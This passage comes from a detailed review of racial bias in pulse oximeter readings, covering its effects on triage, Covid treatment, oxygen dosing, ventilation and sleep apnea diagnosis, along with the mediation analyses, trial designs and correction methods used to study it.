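This is the closest thing to a study of wrong triage decisions caused by oximeter error, but it doesn't identify individual patients whom staff sent home because of a wrong reading. An estimate like this also depends on how well the records show what a slightly lower reading would have changed. Patients with lower readings tend to be sicker in other ways that staff can see, so some decisions attributed to the reading may have had other causes.

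No study seems to have directly counted wrongly triaged patients, which would be hard because people sent home after a reassuring reading rarely have a blood gas test first. There is even less evidence about home monitoring. Parr and colleagues looked for outpatient studies of occult hypoxemia and found none. EXAKT's miss rates suggest that home oximeters could mislead many people at the 94% cut-off, but its patients were on ventilators, not at home using readings to decide whether to call a doctor.

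### Moving to intensive care

Crooks, West and colleagues (2022), in *Differential pulse oximetry readings between ethnic groups and delayed transfer*, looked at a later decision. They collected the last measurements from 748 Covid patients in Nottingham, England, before each patient moved to intensive care. These are the figures for the three largest groups with a recorded ethnicity:

| Group | Patients | Median SpO2 | Median SaO2 | Average breaths a minute |
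|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 420 | 94% | 94.4% | 26 |
| Black or mixed | 48 | 94% | 93.0% | 31 |
| Indian or Pakistani | 53 | 94% | 91.6% | 30 |

After adjustment for age, sex, vaccination and weekend admission, non-White patients took 3.5 more breaths a minute than White patients (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 5.4). At the same oximeter reading, they had less oxygen in their blood and were breathing harder.

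We would expect this pattern if falsely high readings had delayed their transfers. But Crooks and colleagues didn't measure how long anyone waited, and these patients may have been sicker when they reached the hospital. About a quarter of the patients in the table had no blood gas result, and the last blood gas and the last oximeter reading could have been taken at different times.

Fast breathing could have alerted staff to these patients, but NEWS2 makes limited use of it. Any rate of 25 or more breaths a minute gets the maximum of 3 points, so a patient taking 31 breaths a minute scores no higher for breathing rate than one taking 26. If a falsely high SpO2 reading lowers such a patient's total by a point, a further rise in breathing rate can't offset the loss.

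### Recognizing who needs Covid treatment

*Racial and Ethnic Discrepancy in Pulse Oximetry and Delayed Identification of Treatment* (Fawzy, Wu and colleagues, 2022) covers Covid patients in the Johns Hopkins Health System, 1,216 of whom had paired readings. For the same SaO2, the oximeter read 1.2 points higher in Black patients than in White patients (95% confidence interval 0.6 to 1.9).

The researchers used these pairs to build a model that predicts SaO2, then applied it to a separate set of patients. In 1,903 of those patients, predicted SaO2 fell to 94% or below before the oximeter reading did and before staff started oxygen. The researchers counted these patients as eligible for treatment, and assumed staff had recognized that eligibility once the oximeter read 94% or less or the patient was on oxygen.

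At any given moment, a Black patient still waiting to be recognized was 29% less likely to be recognized than a White patient still waiting (hazard ratio 0.71, 95% confidence interval 0.63 to 0.80). For Hispanic patients, the hazard ratio was 0.77 (0.66 to 0.89). Staff never recognized 451 patients, 247 of whom were Black. Among those they did recognize, the median delay was 1.0 hour longer for Black patients than for White patients (0.23 to 1.9).

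Part of this result follows from the method. Suppose a Black patient and a White patient both have a reading of 95%, and the model subtracts 1.7 points for the Black patient and 0.5 for the White patient, giving predicted saturations of 93.3% and 94.5%. Only the Black patient counts as eligible, so only that patient can count as overlooked, even though no blood test has shown a difference between them. The study gives a reasonable estimate of the effect of a 1.2-point average difference in error at a 94% cut-off, but it isn't independent evidence that staff overlooked these particular patients.

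### Whether treatment came later

The same team then repeated the work with real blood gases and treatment times in *Clinical Outcomes Associated With Overestimation of Oxygen Saturation by Pulse Oximetry* (Fawzy, Wu and colleagues, 2023), using records from 186 hospitals in the US chain HCA Healthcare. The main analysis covered 8,635 patients who arrived with a reading of at least 94% and no extra oxygen. A patient had an "unrecognized need" if their first SaO2 was below 94% while the oximeter read 94% or more. The odds of an unrecognized need were 1.46 times as high for Black patients as for White patients (95% confidence interval 1.23 to 1.72), and 1.18 times as high for Hispanic patients as for White patients (1.01 to 1.39).

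The researchers then took the patients whose SaO2 was below 94% and compared those whose oximeter had missed it with those whose oximeter had shown it:

| Outcome | Missed need compared with recognized need (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| Getting remdesivir or dexamethasone | Hazard ratio 0.90 (0.83 to 0.97) |
| Readmission within 30 days | Odds ratio 2.41 (1.39 to 4.18) |
| Death in the hospital or discharge to a hospice | Odds ratio 0.84 (0.71 to 1.01) |
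| Length of stay | 1.4 days shorter (3.1 shorter to 0.2 longer) |

Patients waited a median of 7.3 hours for a drug when the oximeter reading failed to show that they needed it, and 6.5 hours when it did show the need. Deaths were, if anything, less common among patients whose need the reading failed to show. These patients may have been less ill, because an oximeter is much more likely to show 94% in someone whose true saturation is 93% than in someone at 80%.

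The readmission result is more worrying but hard to interpret. Only about 75 of the roughly 3,500 patients in this comparison were readmitted, and a delay of less than an hour seems unlikely to have more than doubled the odds. Falsely high readings later in the stay might have led staff to send some patients home too early, but Fawzy and colleagues didn't test this and say the cause is unclear.

All these patients eventually had a blood gas test that showed their low oxygen. The data don't include patients who never had the test, and they may have done worse.

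### Harm to a patient and a gap between groups

More than 43% of the patients whose need for treatment the oximeter missed were White. Such a miss can delay treatment for a patient of any race, but misses create a gap between groups only if they are more common in one group or cause longer delays there.

Suppose oximeters miss the need for treatment in 30% of White patients. At 1.46 times the odds, they would miss it in about 38% of Black patients. If each miss adds 0.8 hours (48 minutes) to a patient's wait, the overall difference in the HCA data, the additional misses would make the average wait only about 4 minutes longer for Black patients, even though each patient whose need is missed waits the full 48 minutes longer.

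The gap would be much larger if misses delayed treatment more in Black patients, as the HCA medians weakly suggest. Black patients waited 9.5 hours after a miss and 7.4 hours otherwise, while White patients waited 7.1 and 7.2 hours. If we treat those differences as average delays, the gap between the groups is about 50 minutes instead of 4. But the adjusted hazard ratios, 0.88 for Black patients (95% confidence interval 0.72 to 1.07) and 0.96 for White patients (0.85 to 1.10), were too close together to show a real difference, so we can't tell from these data which figure is closer to the truth.

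### How much oxygen patients get

Adjusting a patient's oxygen is a more routine decision, and staff make it many times a day. Gottlieb and colleagues (2022), in *Assessment of Racial and Ethnic Differences in Oxygen Supplementation Among Patients*, studied 3,069 intensive care patients in MIMIC who got oxygen through a nasal cannula, a soft tube with prongs in the nostrils. They averaged each patient's oxygen flow over up to five days. These are the adjusted differences from the 2,667 White patients, with 95% confidence intervals:

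| Group | Patients | SpO2 at the same SaO2 (points) | Oxygen flow (liters a minute) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 207 | +0.92 (0.70 to 1.14) | −0.29 (−0.46 to −0.13) |
| Asian | 83 | +0.60 (0.26 to 0.94) | −0.29 (−0.55 to −0.04) |
| Hispanic | 112 | +0.62 (0.33 to 0.92) | −0.24 (−0.46 to −0.02) |

Race no longer predicted oxygen flow once the researchers controlled for the gap between SpO2 and SaO2. They estimated that this gap accounted for 0.16 liters a minute (0.06 to 0.25) of the racial difference in flow, a little over half.

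It's less clear that the patients who got less oxygen were short of it. NEJM Journal Watch reports average readings of 97.6% for Black patients and 96.7% for White patients. At the same reading, Black patients' true saturation would average about 0.9 points lower than White patients'. That difference is about as large as the gap in readings, so average true saturation was probably similar in the two groups. Some patients could still have needed more oxygen.

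The difference in flow is also small. By a common rule of thumb, 0.3 liters a minute changes the oxygen in the air a patient breathes by about one percentage point. A British trial, UK-ROX, suggests that even deliberately giving less oxygen has little effect on survival in patients on ventilators. According to Walsh-Blackmore in JournalFeed, the trial compared a target SpO2 of 90% with clinicians' usual practice in 16,434 patients. By 90 days, 35.4% of the patients with the lower target had died, compared with 34.9% of the others.

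UK-ROX doesn't show that unnoticed low oxygen is safe. Its staff knew they were aiming for low oxygen levels and could react if a reading dropped below 88%, whereas staff treating a patient with occult hypoxemia can't tell from the reading that they need to react.

Gottlieb and colleagues also suggest that falsely high readings might affect earlier decisions. According to MedTech Dive, they proposed this as a possible reason that Black and Hispanic patients were less likely than White patients to be treated by a cardiology team for heart failure. Their data on nasal oxygen can't test this hypothesis.

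### Who gets a blood gas

Staff can catch an oximeter's error by ordering a blood gas test, but the oximeter reading may also influence whether they order one. *Analysis of Discrepancies Between Pulse Oximetry and Arterial Oxygen Saturation Measurements* (Wong, Charpignon and colleagues, 2021) found that, across five US hospital databases, staff took a blood gas in 5.6% of White patients' hospital encounters, 3.4% of Asian patients', 2.8% of Black patients' and 1.9% of Hispanic patients'. Practical Reviews' *Study Finds Minority, Female ICU Patients Get Fewer, Delayed Oxygen Tests* describes a similar pattern in 184,178 intensive care admissions.

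Reassuring oximeter readings could be part of the reason, but they can't easily explain why women also got fewer tests. The pattern also isn't universal. In the HCA data, Black patients had their first blood gas test after a median of 6.2 hours, compared with 7.4 hours for White patients.

### Diagnosing sleep apnea

In sleep apnea, a person's breathing repeatedly weakens or stops during sleep. Clinics grade its severity by the number of interruptions per hour, and one standard method counts an interruption only if the oximeter shows a drop in oxygen saturation of at least 4 percentage points.

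In the 2026 sleep study by Azarbarzin and colleagues, the share of interruptions that met this rule was lower in Black participants in both US cohorts, by 21% in one and 20% in the other. Healthcare in Europe gives no confidence intervals for these figures. A difference that size could change a diagnosis. Clinics commonly class 5 to 14 interruptions an hour as mild sleep apnea and 15 to 29 as moderate. If a patient's count should be 18 and the oximeter misses a fifth of the interruptions, the recorded count is about 14, and moderate sleep apnea is classed as mild.

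Severity was also graded by how much the heart rate rose after each interruption, and this method showed no comparable racial difference. The heart rate measure was associated with later heart disease or death in Black participants in both cohorts, while the oxygen measures were not significantly associated with either. This suggests that the oxygen measures may miss something important about these patients' illness.

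Smaller real drops in oxygen could still explain the result. Saturation falls slowly at first and then faster, so someone who starts at a higher level loses fewer points from the same interruption. MD Newsline summarizes an earlier analysis of 1,955 people from one of the cohorts, in which the average waking SpO2 was 96.1% in Black participants and 95.7% in White participants. The difference could be real, which would make the drops smaller, or it could be oximeter error. Blood samples taken during sleep could distinguish between these explanations. The study also didn't follow participants after diagnosis, so we don't know how many missed out on treatment.

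### Organ failure and death

The evidence most often cited for serious harm compares patients who had hidden hypoxemia with patients who didn't. Wong and colleagues took the first blood gas from each of 87,971 hospital encounters. They defined hidden hypoxemia as an SaO2 below 88% with an SpO2 of 88% or more. These are the shares of patients who died in the hospital, with differences and intervals calculated from the raw counts:

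| Group | Hidden hypoxemia | No hypoxemia | Difference in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 26.1% | 15.0% | 11.0 (9.4 to 12.7) |
| Black | 20.6% | 14.7% | 6.0 (4.0 to 7.9) |
| Hispanic | 24.1% | 19.5% | 4.6 (−2.5 to 11.8) |
| Asian | 21.3% | 15.7% | 5.6 (−2.8 to 14.0) |

Patients with hidden hypoxemia also had worse organ failure. A day after the blood gas test, their average SOFA score was 7.2, compared with 6.3 in the other patients, a difference of 0.9 points (about 0.7 to 1.1). Fewer than half of the encounters had SOFA scores. The differences in deaths and organ failure remained after adjustment for age, sex and the SOFA score at the time of the test.

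*Disparities in Hypoxemia Detection by Pulse Oximetry Across Self-Identified Racial Groups* (Henry, Hanson and colleagues, 2022) covered 26,603 patients at three US academic medical centers and used a stricter definition of occult hypoxemia (SpO2 of 92% or more). The odds of death for patients with occult hypoxemia were 2.96 times as high as for those without it among surgical patients (95% confidence interval 1.20 to 7.28) and 1.36 times as high among intensive care patients (1.03 to 1.80). Surgical patients with occult hypoxemia also had 2.5 fewer days out of the hospital (1.2 to 3.9), but intensive care patients showed no clear difference.

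In both studies, occult hypoxemia was associated with a higher risk of death. But the patients without hypoxemia in Wong and colleagues' study had an SaO2 of at least 88%, and patients with low oxygen would probably die more often than that group even if every oximeter were perfect. To measure the harm of missing low oxygen, we would need to compare patients with equally low SaO2 whose oximeters did and didn't show it. The HCA study came closer to making this comparison and found no increase in deaths, though many of its patients may have had only slightly low oxygen. Wong and colleagues say that their study can't establish cause.

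Any deaths caused by hidden hypoxemia don't show up as higher overall mortality among Black patients. In Wong and colleagues' data, 15.1% of Black patients and 15.6% of White patients died, while hidden hypoxemia affected 6.9% of Black patients and 4.9% of White patients. Even if hidden hypoxemia caused the whole 6-point difference in mortality between Black patients with and without it, the 2 additional cases per 100 would lead to about 1 extra death per 1,000 Black patients. That would be serious across a whole country, but other differences between the groups, such as the Black patients' lower average age, could easily hide it.

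### From the monitor to the model

Nearly all of this evidence is about doctors and nurses reading oximeters, and it applies most directly to simple rules. Software that flags Covid patients for treatment at a reading of 94% will miss the same patients as a doctor who follows that rule. NEWS2 has similar cut-offs.

The link between oximeter errors and treatment decisions is less well established for trained models. The blood gas experiment by Martins and colleagues showed that large oximeter errors change which patients a model flags, but it did not show how staff would have responded. No study seems to have followed an oximeter error through a trained model to a changed decision and then to a patient's outcome.

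It's also uncertain whether clinicians would catch a model's mistakes. A false reading influenced the Toronto doctors even though they had the infant in front of them. Clinicians who see only a risk score, and not the SpO2 behind it, might find the error harder to notice, but they may also trust a model less than they trust a monitor. Both of these are guesses that still need to be tested.

Models trained on past treatment decisions could repeat the biases in them. Leo Anthony Celi, the senior author of the nasal oxygen study, told Harvard Medical School that researchers need to understand the biases in such data before training algorithms on them. The study's records come from MIMIC, and a model trained on them to recommend how much oxygen to give would learn to recommend less for patients with higher readings. It would therefore tend to recommend less for Black patients, even if race were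 not an input.

A model that predicts how ill patients will become could do better than the oximeter alone. In Nottingham, the patients whose blood oxygen was lower than the oximeter showed were breathing faster. NEWS2 gives every breathing rate of 25 or more the same score. A model that used the exact rate might have ranked these patients as sicker, but nobody has tried this on them.

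## How much of the difference in care the oximeter causes

Oximeter error is only one possible reason that Black patients get less care than White patients. *Clinician behavior when skin tone affects test results* (Alsan, Einav and colleagues, 2026) compared Black and White patients who had the same oximeter reading, using 3.5 million emergency visits to US veterans' hospitals. The Black patients got less follow-up care, including less extra oxygen, according to *How a biased medical device is widening the racial health gap*, an account from SIEPR, a Stanford economics institute. If oximeters read too high in Black patients, those patients had less oxygen in their blood than White patients with the same reading, so they should have received more care.

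A false reading can't explain a gap in care between patients whose readings are equal. Suppose staff give extra oxygen to 10% of White patients with a reading of 93% and 6% of those with a reading of 94%. For Black patients, the figures are 9% and 5%. If two patients have a true saturation of 93%, but the oximeter reads 93% for the White patient and 94% for the Black patient, their chances of getting oxygen are 10% and 5%. The false reading accounts for 4 points of that 5-point gap, and different treatment at the same reading accounts for the other 1. Alsan and colleagues' comparison would detect only that 1 point.

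Their approach has the important advantage of including patients who never had a blood gas test, whom most oximeter studies leave out. But measuring the other 4 points requires knowing the true saturation and separating the oximeter's error from everything else that differs between the groups.

### Splitting a difference into paths

Researchers use mediation analysis to try to estimate how much of the racial difference in care comes from oximeter error. A mediator is a step between a cause and an outcome. Oximeter error may be a mediator between race and treatment, because darker skin raises the reading and a higher reading makes staff less likely to act. Illness may be another, because if Black patients have had worse access to health care, they may arrive with weaker circulation or more kidney disease, which would affect their treatment even if the oximeter were perfect. Race may also affect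 treatment through the hospital a patient goes to or the way staff behave.

The simplest method uses two regressions, as Evidence for Action's *Unveiling Causal Mechanisms Through Mediation Analysis* explains. The first estimates the racial difference in treatment, and the second adds the mediator. The mediator's share is the part of the difference that disappears in the second regression. Gottlieb and colleagues used a simple mediation analysis and attributed a little over half of the racial difference in oxygen flow to oximeter error.

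A small overall difference can conceal larger ones that partly cancel out. Plečko, Secombe and colleagues (2025), in *An Algorithmic Approach for Causal Health Equity*, studied deaths among 38,844 intensive care patients in MIMIC. The death rate was 0.8 percentage points higher in White patients than in Black patients, and the researchers split that gap into three parts:

0.8 = 1.1 − 1.3 + 1.0

White patients were 6.3 years older on average, and differences in age and sex added 1.1 points to the gap. Black patients had more chronic illness and more unplanned admissions, which reduced the gap by 1.3 points. The remaining 1.0 point is the "direct effect", meaning that Black patients were more likely to survive than White patients with the same age, diagnosis and severity of illness.

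"Direct" here means only that the effect doesn't pass through any mediator in the analysis. Plečko and colleagues suspect that the effect arises from differences in who is admitted to intensive care. If more Black patients are admitted with preventable conditions because they have poor access to primary care, those patients may be less ill than White patients who look similar in the records. They found the same pattern in Australia, where Indigenous people were 182% more likely than others to enter intensive care for a medical reason.

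### When illness affects both the error and the treatment

The two-regression method can fail if another factor affects both the mediator and the outcome. Researchers can usually adjust for that factor, but the method still fails if race affects it too. *Associations of COVID-19 Hospitalizations, ICU Admissions, and Mortality*, a study of Louisiana, notes that this problem is hard to avoid when race is the supposed cause. Poor circulation is a likely example because it may be more common in Black patients, can worsen oximeter error, and makes intensive treatment more likely.

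Consider an invented example about invasive ventilation, in which a machine breathes for the patient through a tube in the windpipe. Black patients average 1 point more than White patients on a scale of illness. Skin tone makes their oximeter readings 1 percentage point too high, and each point of illness adds another. Each point of illness raises the chance of ventilation by 3 percentage points, while each point of oximeter error lowers it by 1:

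| Path from race to ventilation | Effect on Black patients' ventilation rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Skin tone raises the reading, so staff ventilate less | −1 |
| Illness raises the reading, so staff ventilate less | −1 |
| Illness makes ventilation necessary | +3 |
| All paths together | +1 |

Patients with larger oximeter errors are on ventilators more often because they are sicker. If an analyst leaves out illness, and illness explains half of the variation in error within each group, the two-regression method will attribute the entire +1 to oximeter error. The true effect of the error from skin tone is −1, so the estimate has the wrong sign.

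### The dispute over race as a cause

Researchers also disagree about whether race can be a cause in this sense. A causal effect is usually a comparison between what happened and what would have happened otherwise, and it isn't obvious what it would mean for the same patient to have been another race. *Inferential challenges when assessing racial/ethnic health disparities in environmental research* reports that many authors don't consider race a well-defined intervention, though others don't think a cause has to be one. Researchers disagree less about experiments that change only what a decision-maker sees, such as those that give clinicians fictitious cases with the patient's race assigned at random.

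Critics such as Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, whom Leavitt (2026) discusses in *Which Effect of Race?*, also object that race consists partly of the social circumstances that go with it, so comparing a Black person and a White person with identical circumstances removes part of what race is. Leavitt replies that race has several well-defined effects and that researchers have to choose among them. One holds all other traits equal, while another lets them differ as they do in society. The choice can change the answer. In Leavitt's reanalysis of a campaign experiment, Hispanic voters favored a Hispanic candidate when other traits differed as they do in society, but not when those traits were held equal.

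The same choice affects the ventilation example. If Black patients have poorer circulation because of unequal health care, and poor circulation makes the oximeter read too high, a researcher has to decide whether to count the resulting error as racial bias in the device. The −1 in the first row of the table excludes this error.

VanderWeele and Robinson (2014), in *On the causal interpretation of race in regressions*, show that some estimates can describe how much of a racial inequality would remain if another factor, such as income, were distributed equally. For oximeters, the equivalent question is how much of the gap in care would remain if the devices were equally accurate on everyone. A hospital can change its oximeters, so we can answer this question without imagining a change in a patient's race.

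### Following one path to the ventilator

Zhang, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Path-specific effects for pulse-oximetry guided decisions in critical care*, tried to separate the oxygen readings from other mediators. They studied invasive ventilation in eICU and MIMIC with five kinds of variables:

| Symbol | What it contains |
|---|---|
| X | Race, Black or White |
| Z | Age, sex and health before intensive care |
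| W | Clinical measurements after admission, such as lactate, temperature and breathing rate |
| V | SpO2, SaO2 and the difference between them |
| Y | Whether staff ventilated the patient, or how long the first ventilation lasted |

In their causal diagram, race can affect W, V and Y. The clinical measurements in W can affect the oxygen values in V, and both can affect ventilation. Z can influence all of these and may be correlated with race. The researchers wanted the effect that goes from race to V and then to Y, without passing through W. They call it the V-specific direct effect, or VDE:

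VDE = E[Y(Black)] − E[Y(Black, V(White, W(Black)))]

E means an average. The first term is the average outcome if all the patients were Black. The second is the average outcome if only their oxygen values were then changed, to what they would be for White patients with the same clinical measurements. A negative VDE means the oxygen values lead to less ventilation for Black patients. In the invented example, the VDE is −1.

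Nobody can observe the second term, but under the assumptions in the diagram it equals a sum that researchers can estimate from records:

Σ E[Y | Black, w, v, z] × P(v | White, w, z) × P(w | Black, z) × P(z)

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. It starts with patients of a given age, sex and earlier health (z). It assigns them the clinical measurements seen in similar Black patients (w), then the oxygen values seen in White patients with those measurements (v). It then takes the share of Black patients with that combination who were on a ventilator, and averages over all the combinations.

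The analysis covered 37,222 admissions in eICU and 4,897 in MIMIC. All of them lasted at least 24 hours and had at least one SpO2 reading matched to an SaO2 value. These are the estimated effects for Black patients, with the published 95% confidence intervals:

| Outcome | eICU | MIMIC |
|---|---|---|
| Ventilation rate (percentage points) | −0.21 (−0.23 to −0.19) | −0.46 (−0.56 to −0.36) |
| Length of first ventilation (hours) | +2.3 (2.2 to 2.5) | +7.4 (6.9 to 7.9) |

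The effect on the ventilation rate is in the direction we would expect from falsely high readings, but it is tiny. The estimates amount to roughly eight of the about 4,000 Black patients in the eICU data and roughly two of the about 400 in the MIMIC data. Zhang and colleagues suggest that clinicians may be using other information when they decide whom to ventilate.

The confidence intervals are almost certainly too narrow. The one for the ventilation rate in MIMIC is only 0.2 percentage points wide. When the researchers tested their method on simulated data modeled on eICU, with 32,000 patients and a true effect of zero, the standard error was 0.7 points, more than three times the effect they estimated in the real eICU data.

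One possible explanation is that the published intervals show the uncertainty in the average of the 500 random resamples, which is much smaller than the uncertainty in the effect itself. If so, the correct intervals would be about 22 times wider (the square root of 500), and all four would include zero.

### What happens without the other mediators

Zhang and colleagues also repeated the analysis without the clinical measurements in W, which they say earlier work on oximeters had left out. They report that omitting them can exaggerate the effect or reverse its direction.

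In one of their simulations, the true effect was −0.163. The single-mediator method was off by 0.312, nearly twice the size of the effect, while the new method was off by 0.006. In simulations modeled on eICU and MIMIC, where the true effect on the ventilation rate was about zero, the single-mediator method was off by 2.4 and 2.7 percentage points, in opposite directions. Both errors are much larger than the effects in the real data.

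The simulation results are a good reason to distrust simple mediation analyses of oximeter error, including the one of oxygen flow. They don't prove that the new estimates are right, because the researchers generated the simulated patients from the same kind of diagram that their method assumes.

### Why longer ventilation is hard to interpret

A falsely high reading could lengthen ventilation by delaying its start until the patient is sicker. It could also shorten ventilation by leading staff to remove the tube too early. The study provides little evidence about early removal because its oxygen values come only from before the first ventilation.

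In both databases, Black patients were ventilated for much longer when SpO2 was 90 to 95% and the reading was 10 to 20 points too high. This fits the idea that false reassurance delays treatment. But ventilation was also longer when SpO2 was 80 to 90% and the reading was 10 to 20 points too low, even though such a reading shouldn't reassure anyone. Some of these subgroups may have had as few as 20 patients, and some errors that large probably come from badly drawn blood samples.

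Zhang and colleagues note that the MIMIC result broadly matches reported racial differences in end-of-life care. If such differences explain why Black patients spent longer on ventilators, the oximeter may have contributed little to the extra time.

### True saturation is part of the mediator

The biggest problem with using these results to judge oximeters is that V includes SaO2. Black and White patients with the same clinical measurements may have different amounts of oxygen in their blood, and any effect of that difference counts toward the VDE.

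Suppose that staff respond only to the oximeter, and that each point by which the reading falls raises the ventilation rate by 1 percentage point:

| Black patients compared with White patients | Effect of true saturation | Effect of oximeter error | VDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| True saturation 2 points lower, oximeter accurate | +2 | 0 | +2 |
| True saturation equal, oximeter reads 1 point higher | 0 | −1 | −1 |
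| True saturation 1 point lower, oximeter reads 1 point higher | +1 | −1 | 0 |

In the first row, the VDE is positive even though the oximeter is perfect. In the last row, it is zero even though oximeter error keeps some Black patients off a ventilator. A small VDE like the one for the ventilation rate could therefore mean that oximeter error doesn't matter, or that two larger effects cancel out.

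Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that V includes variables that "are not intrinsically unfair", but argue that using all the oxygen values captures the mechanism more fully. Moving SaO2 into W would be a better way to measure the effect of the device, because the analysis would then compare patients with the same true saturation, and V would contain only the oximeter reading.

### Hidden causes and the two databases

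The method also assumes that no unmeasured factor affects both W and V. If one does, the VDE can't be calculated even with unlimited data. Shock could be such a factor, because it raises lactate, which is in W, and weakens the pulse signal, which can affect the oximeter reading in V. In eICU, the hospital could also affect both which blood tests patients get and which oximeter staff use, but the researchers don't list it among the background variables.

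The arrow between W and V may also point the wrong way. It allows clinical measurements to affect oxygen values but not the reverse, yet low oxygen can make a patient breathe faster. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they don't model the order of events. For patients who never went on a ventilator, they averaged measurements up to discharge and gave the latest ones the most weight, so those patients' readings may have been better partly because they had recovered.

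Researchers can sometimes calculate how strong a hidden cause would have to be to overturn a result. Zhang and colleagues don't report such a calculation. *Causal Fairness for Survival Analysis* (2026), which splits racial gaps in intensive care survival in a similar way, leaves it to future work.

The results also differ between the two databases. The estimated effect on the length of ventilation is about three times as large in MIMIC as in eICU. The effect of race that did not pass through either mediator also differed in sign. For the ventilation rate it was negative in eICU and positive in MIMIC, while for the length of ventilation it was positive in eICU and negative in MIMIC. Local practices at MIMIC's one hospital may explain part of this, but the differences make it hard to apply either result elsewhere.

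A 2024 preprint found a similar disagreement between databases at an earlier step, the link between race and occult hypoxemia. Clinical differences between Black and White patients accounted for 9.2% of the racial gap in occult hypoxemia in eICU and 44.4% in MIMIC. If the gap were 4 percentage points in both databases, clinical differences would account for about 0.4 points in eICU and 1.8 points in MIMIC.

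More than half of the gap remained in each database, as we would expect if skin pigment were the main cause. But we can't use the remainder to measure the oximeter's error, because it also includes the effect of any illness that the records miss. That effect may be larger in one database than in the other.

### A trial of oximeters

The most convincing study would change the oximeter and measure the effect on the gap in care. Sun, Iwashyna and colleagues (2025) describe such a hypothetical trial in Covid patients in *An Integrated Target Study and Target Trial Framework*. Researchers would enroll Black and White patients with similar medical needs, then randomly assign the patients in each group to oximeters with different, preset amounts of racial bias. Staff wouldn't know which device a patient had or what the patient's true oxygen saturation was.

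The researchers would match patients on medical need because it is a fair reason for treating people differently. They wouldn't match on smoking or neighborhood poverty, because doing so could remove part of the unfairness they want to measure. The effect of a biased device is then:

effect = (Black rate − White rate with the biased device) − (Black rate − White rate with the unbiased device)

Suppose that with the biased device, 44% of Black patients and 50% of White patients get dexamethasone within a day, and that with an unbiased device, 48% and 50% do. The gap is 6 percentage points with the biased device and 2 with the unbiased one, so the device's bias accounts for 4 of the original 6 points.

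Sun and colleagues consider this trial unethical because it would assign Black patients to devices with a known bias. They simulate it instead, using records from five Johns Hopkins hospitals. They start with each patient's SaO2, add a random error typical of the imagined device, and use a model of past decisions to predict whether staff would have given the drug.

This method addresses the right question, but it still assumes the records contain every important reason for treatment. It also includes only patients who had a blood gas taken within 10 minutes after an oximeter reading. Staff who had the blood gas result could ignore a false oximeter reading, so the method may underestimate the effect on patients who never get the test.

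A real trial would be easier to justify if it compared a hospital's current oximeters with more accurate ones. Each patient could wear both, and staff would see the readings from only one, chosen at random. An alarm would sound if the hidden device showed dangerously low oxygen. Researchers would measure skin tone and compare the racial gap in care between the two arms. They could include ordinary ward patients, because the trial wouldn't need a blood gas test from every patient.

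If about 30% of patients were admitted to the hospital, a trial would need roughly 27,000 patients, half of them Black, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3.1-percentage-point change in the racial gap in admissions. That is the estimated effect UCSF reports for Covid patients. The researchers could also feed each device's readings into a prediction model to see which patients triggered an alert with only one of the devices and what staff did for them.

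## Correcting the readings, the models and the testing rules

A hospital doesn't have to wait for a trial of oximeters to correct the readings, adjust the models that use them or buy more accurate oximeters. Most of these remedies work better on average error than on random scatter.

### Subtracting a constant by race

The simplest correction is to subtract the average error. If an oximeter reads 1 point higher on average for Black patients than for White patients, software could take 1 point off every Black patient's reading. Patwari, Huang and Bonetta-Misteli argue against this in *Racial Disparities in Pulse Oximetry Cannot Be Fixed With Race-Based Correction* because readings also scatter more in Black patients. In about 218,000 pairs of readings from eICU, the oximeter was off by more than 10 points in 8.1% of pairs from Black patients and 4.9% from White patients.

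Suppose an oximeter has no measurement bias in group A and a scatter of 2 points. In group B it reads 1 point high, with a scatter of 3. An alarm sounds when the reading is below 90%. If the errors follow a bell curve, these are the chances of a mistake:

| Group | Correction | Misses a patient at 88% | False alarm for a patient at 94% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | 16% | 2% |
| B | None | 37% | 5% |
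| B | Subtract 1 point | 25% | 9% |
| B | Subtract 2 points | 16% | 16% |

Subtracting 1 point from group B's readings removes their measurement bias, but the oximeter still misses more cases in group B than in group A. Subtracting 2 points equalizes the misses but causes seven times as many false alarms in group B as in group A. Subtracting a constant can equalize the misses or the false alarms, but not both.

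Patwari and colleagues found the same trade-off in the eICU data. A reading of 88% or less detected 30% of low-oxygen cases (SaO2 below 88%) in White patients and 22% in Black patients, with false alarm rates of 2.5% and 2.8%. Raising the cut-off by 2 points for Black patients alone increased their detection rate to 29.4% and their false alarm rate to 4.0%.

A hospital willing to accept more false alarms can miss fewer cases without using race. If the hospital in the example raised the cut-off from 90% to 92% for everyone, misses would fall to 16% in group B, just as they do when software subtracts 2 points, and to 2% in group A. Both groups would have false alarms 16% of the time, and the gap in misses between them would remain.

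The error also varies too much to correct with a single constant. In the eICU data, the average gap between Black and White patients was about 1.7 points for readings of 87 to 96%, but 0.9 points for higher readings. The gap also depends on the device. In *Pulse oximeter performance and skin pigment* (2025), Hughes, Chen and colleagues tested 34 oximeters on healthy volunteers and found that only 11 read higher on dark skin than on light skin. Subtracting a point from the readings of an oximeter without that error would introduce a new error.

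### Correcting for measured skin tone

If pigment causes the error, it makes more sense to correct for skin tone than for race. *Skin tone corrected pulse oximetry models* proposes adding a term for melanin to R, the ratio that an oximeter converts into a percentage. If pigment lowers R by 0.04, for instance, adding 0.04 back reduces the reading by about 1 point. The correction greatly reduced the error in simulations of light reflected from skin, but it still needs testing on patients.

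Measuring skin tone accurately enough shouldn't be the main obstacle. In the EXAKT study, Martin and colleagues measured each patient's skin tone as an individual typology angle, with a typical error of about 3 degrees. The oximeters in the study read 0.6 to 1.5 points higher at an angle of −44 degrees than at 46. If the oximeter error changes steadily with skin tone, a 3-degree mistake would alter the correction by at most 0.05 points. Judging skin tone by eye is less reliable. *The performance of 11 fingertip pulse oximeters during hypoxemia* found that a common color scale often put people in the dark category when a spectrophotometer did not.

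The benefit of correcting for pigment depends on how much of the scatter in the readings comes from pigment. Suppose the error from pigment varies between patients with a standard deviation of 1 point. If the total scatter is 1.5 points, as in carefully planned studies, a perfect correction would reduce it to 1.1. If the total is 5 points, as in some hospital records, it would fall only to 4.9. The true benefit may be closer to the first case, because faults in hospital records inflate the scatter.

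Some oximeters would remain too inaccurate even if their average error were fully corrected. *Accuracy and Bias of Pulse Oximetry in the Intensive Care Unit* tested three devices on 100 patients. Two had a root-mean-square error (ARMS) of 3.4 and 3.6 percentage points, above the FDA's limit of 3. Their average errors were 1.15 and 1.45 points, and removing those would lower the ARMS only to about 3.2 and 3.3.

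### Learning a correction from other data

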